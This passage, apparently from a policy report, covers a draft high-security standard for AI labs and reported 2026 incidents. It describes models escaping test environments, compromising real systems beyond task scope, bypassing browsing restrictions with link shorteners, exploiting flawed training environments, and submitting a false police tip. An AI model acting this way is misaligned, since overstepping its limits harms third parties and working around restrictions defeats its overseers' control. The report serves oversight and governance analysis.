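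| Personnel | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; two people to authorise critical operations | Interview staff and their referees, and restrict some people's work after they leave |
| Supply chain | Checks for counterfeit or altered parts; screening of all outside data | Approve suppliers, pass the rules on to subcontractors, and have people review incoming data |

The limit on how fast data can leave an enclave works like the insurer's payment cap. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days, giving the company far longer to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 60 pages of plain text a second, enough for staff to read the model's answers. These figures are invented, but they illustrate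 why Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that still holds if other defences fail.

The same limit gets in the way of legitimate work. Developers may want to train one model across several sites, which requires moving large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, they would have to make transfers above the limit on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit could make such training impractical.

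Under the SL5 draft, each company decides which models need this protection, and an executive who wants fast research has a reason to leave a model off the list. Someone outside research should make that decision or be able to challenge it. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager would also approve its secure buildings. A developer that adopted the draft would need an independent auditor to check those approvals, because the security officer would be certifying arrangements she runs.

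Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Construction and chip design take years, so a company that waited until it felt threatened would start too late. This is a good reason to plan early, but a weaker reason to accept the full cost today.

Even full compliance with the draft might not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and they know of no reliable way to detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. They treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider, but have not yet written measures specifically for it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it does not commit either company to following it.

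### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 began in test environments, which even a perfectly isolated headquarters would not have covered. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

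That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found more transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and these revealed a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

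Reading 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would take one person about 90 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI system. But Claude may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. People should check a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the first scan did not flag.

A different failure occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave the model internet access, as was AISI's standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic found a rate of under 0.01% in another model's monitored outputs, but the two rates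 are not directly comparable because one run contains many outputs and AISI tested a model without its cyber safeguards. Even so, a low rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a model will behave in such tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's operations and the models. Anthropic had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The test instructions contributed by stating that there was no internet access.

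The failure came after months of work on security. From April, Anthropic had prioritised its defences over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By its own account, Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

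Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents because they took place in a partner's environment. That is a fair account of where the fault occurred, but the model was Anthropic's, and Anthropic decided to let a partner run it without safeguards. Under the EU code's division of responsibilities, an Anthropic executive should own that risk wherever the test takes place.

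Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until its partners agreed to new practices. Tests now run without internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each one. Before the real test begins, partners should have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't succeed within the rules may look for a way around them. Partners should tell the model exactly what is out of bounds and use monitoring that stops a run as soon as the model leaves the permitted scope.

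Anthropic also found a weakness in its checks on training. Models learn partly by practising tasks in simulated environments, and a badly built environment can reward cheating. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. But human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents.

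### A false tip to the police

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) were less serious but involved more ordinary work. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it could not complete its task.

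Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. In one case, on 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form with a tip to the Philadelphia police. It claimed that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A browsing tool that could read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip, even if nobody had anticipated that the model might fill in a police form.

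Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found that it had never reached an investigator. The harm was small only because the website's spam filter had caught the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny puts that delay at two months.

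A board reviewing such a case should ask separately how long it took to discover the action and how long it then took to tell the people affected. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. The second depends on who has authority to contact an outside organisation and whether that person has to wait for a wider investigation to finish. The law would probably not have forced anyone to answer either question, since a false tip that went to spam appears to fall below the reporting thresholds of both SB 53 and the EU code.

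*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches models bypassing site limits. This is a sensible default, though tests on copies of websites may reveal less about how an agent behaves on real ones. Someone whose project is waiting for web access should not decide whether the monitoring is good enough.

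### The companies, their critics and the Commission

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved, and is changing its training. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

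The Philadelphia police responded that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It makes little difference to the people affected that the model had no malicious aim or that worse incidents had happened elsewhere.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company could probably fix its operational failings, but he is much more pessimistic about every developer, including Anthropic, if the problem goes deeper than operations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed or paused some work, but neither is stopping. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a verifiable way for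 the whole industry to slow down together, which leaves open how much Anthropic should slow down alone.

The number of incidents a developer discloses is a poor basis for comparing developers. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune, and Anthropic published several accounts between July and October. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a company that searches none, so a developer with no reported incidents may not have looked for them. Regulators and customers would learn more by asking each developer what share of its agents' activity it monitors and who outside the company has checked the answer.

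Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to formally ask developers such questions. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed give it an obvious reason to use that power.

A developer might argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The code that both companies signed applies to a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market, and lists cyberattacks among the breaches they should report. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission's power to punish comes from the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission could have little power over the stage at which models run with their safeguards off.
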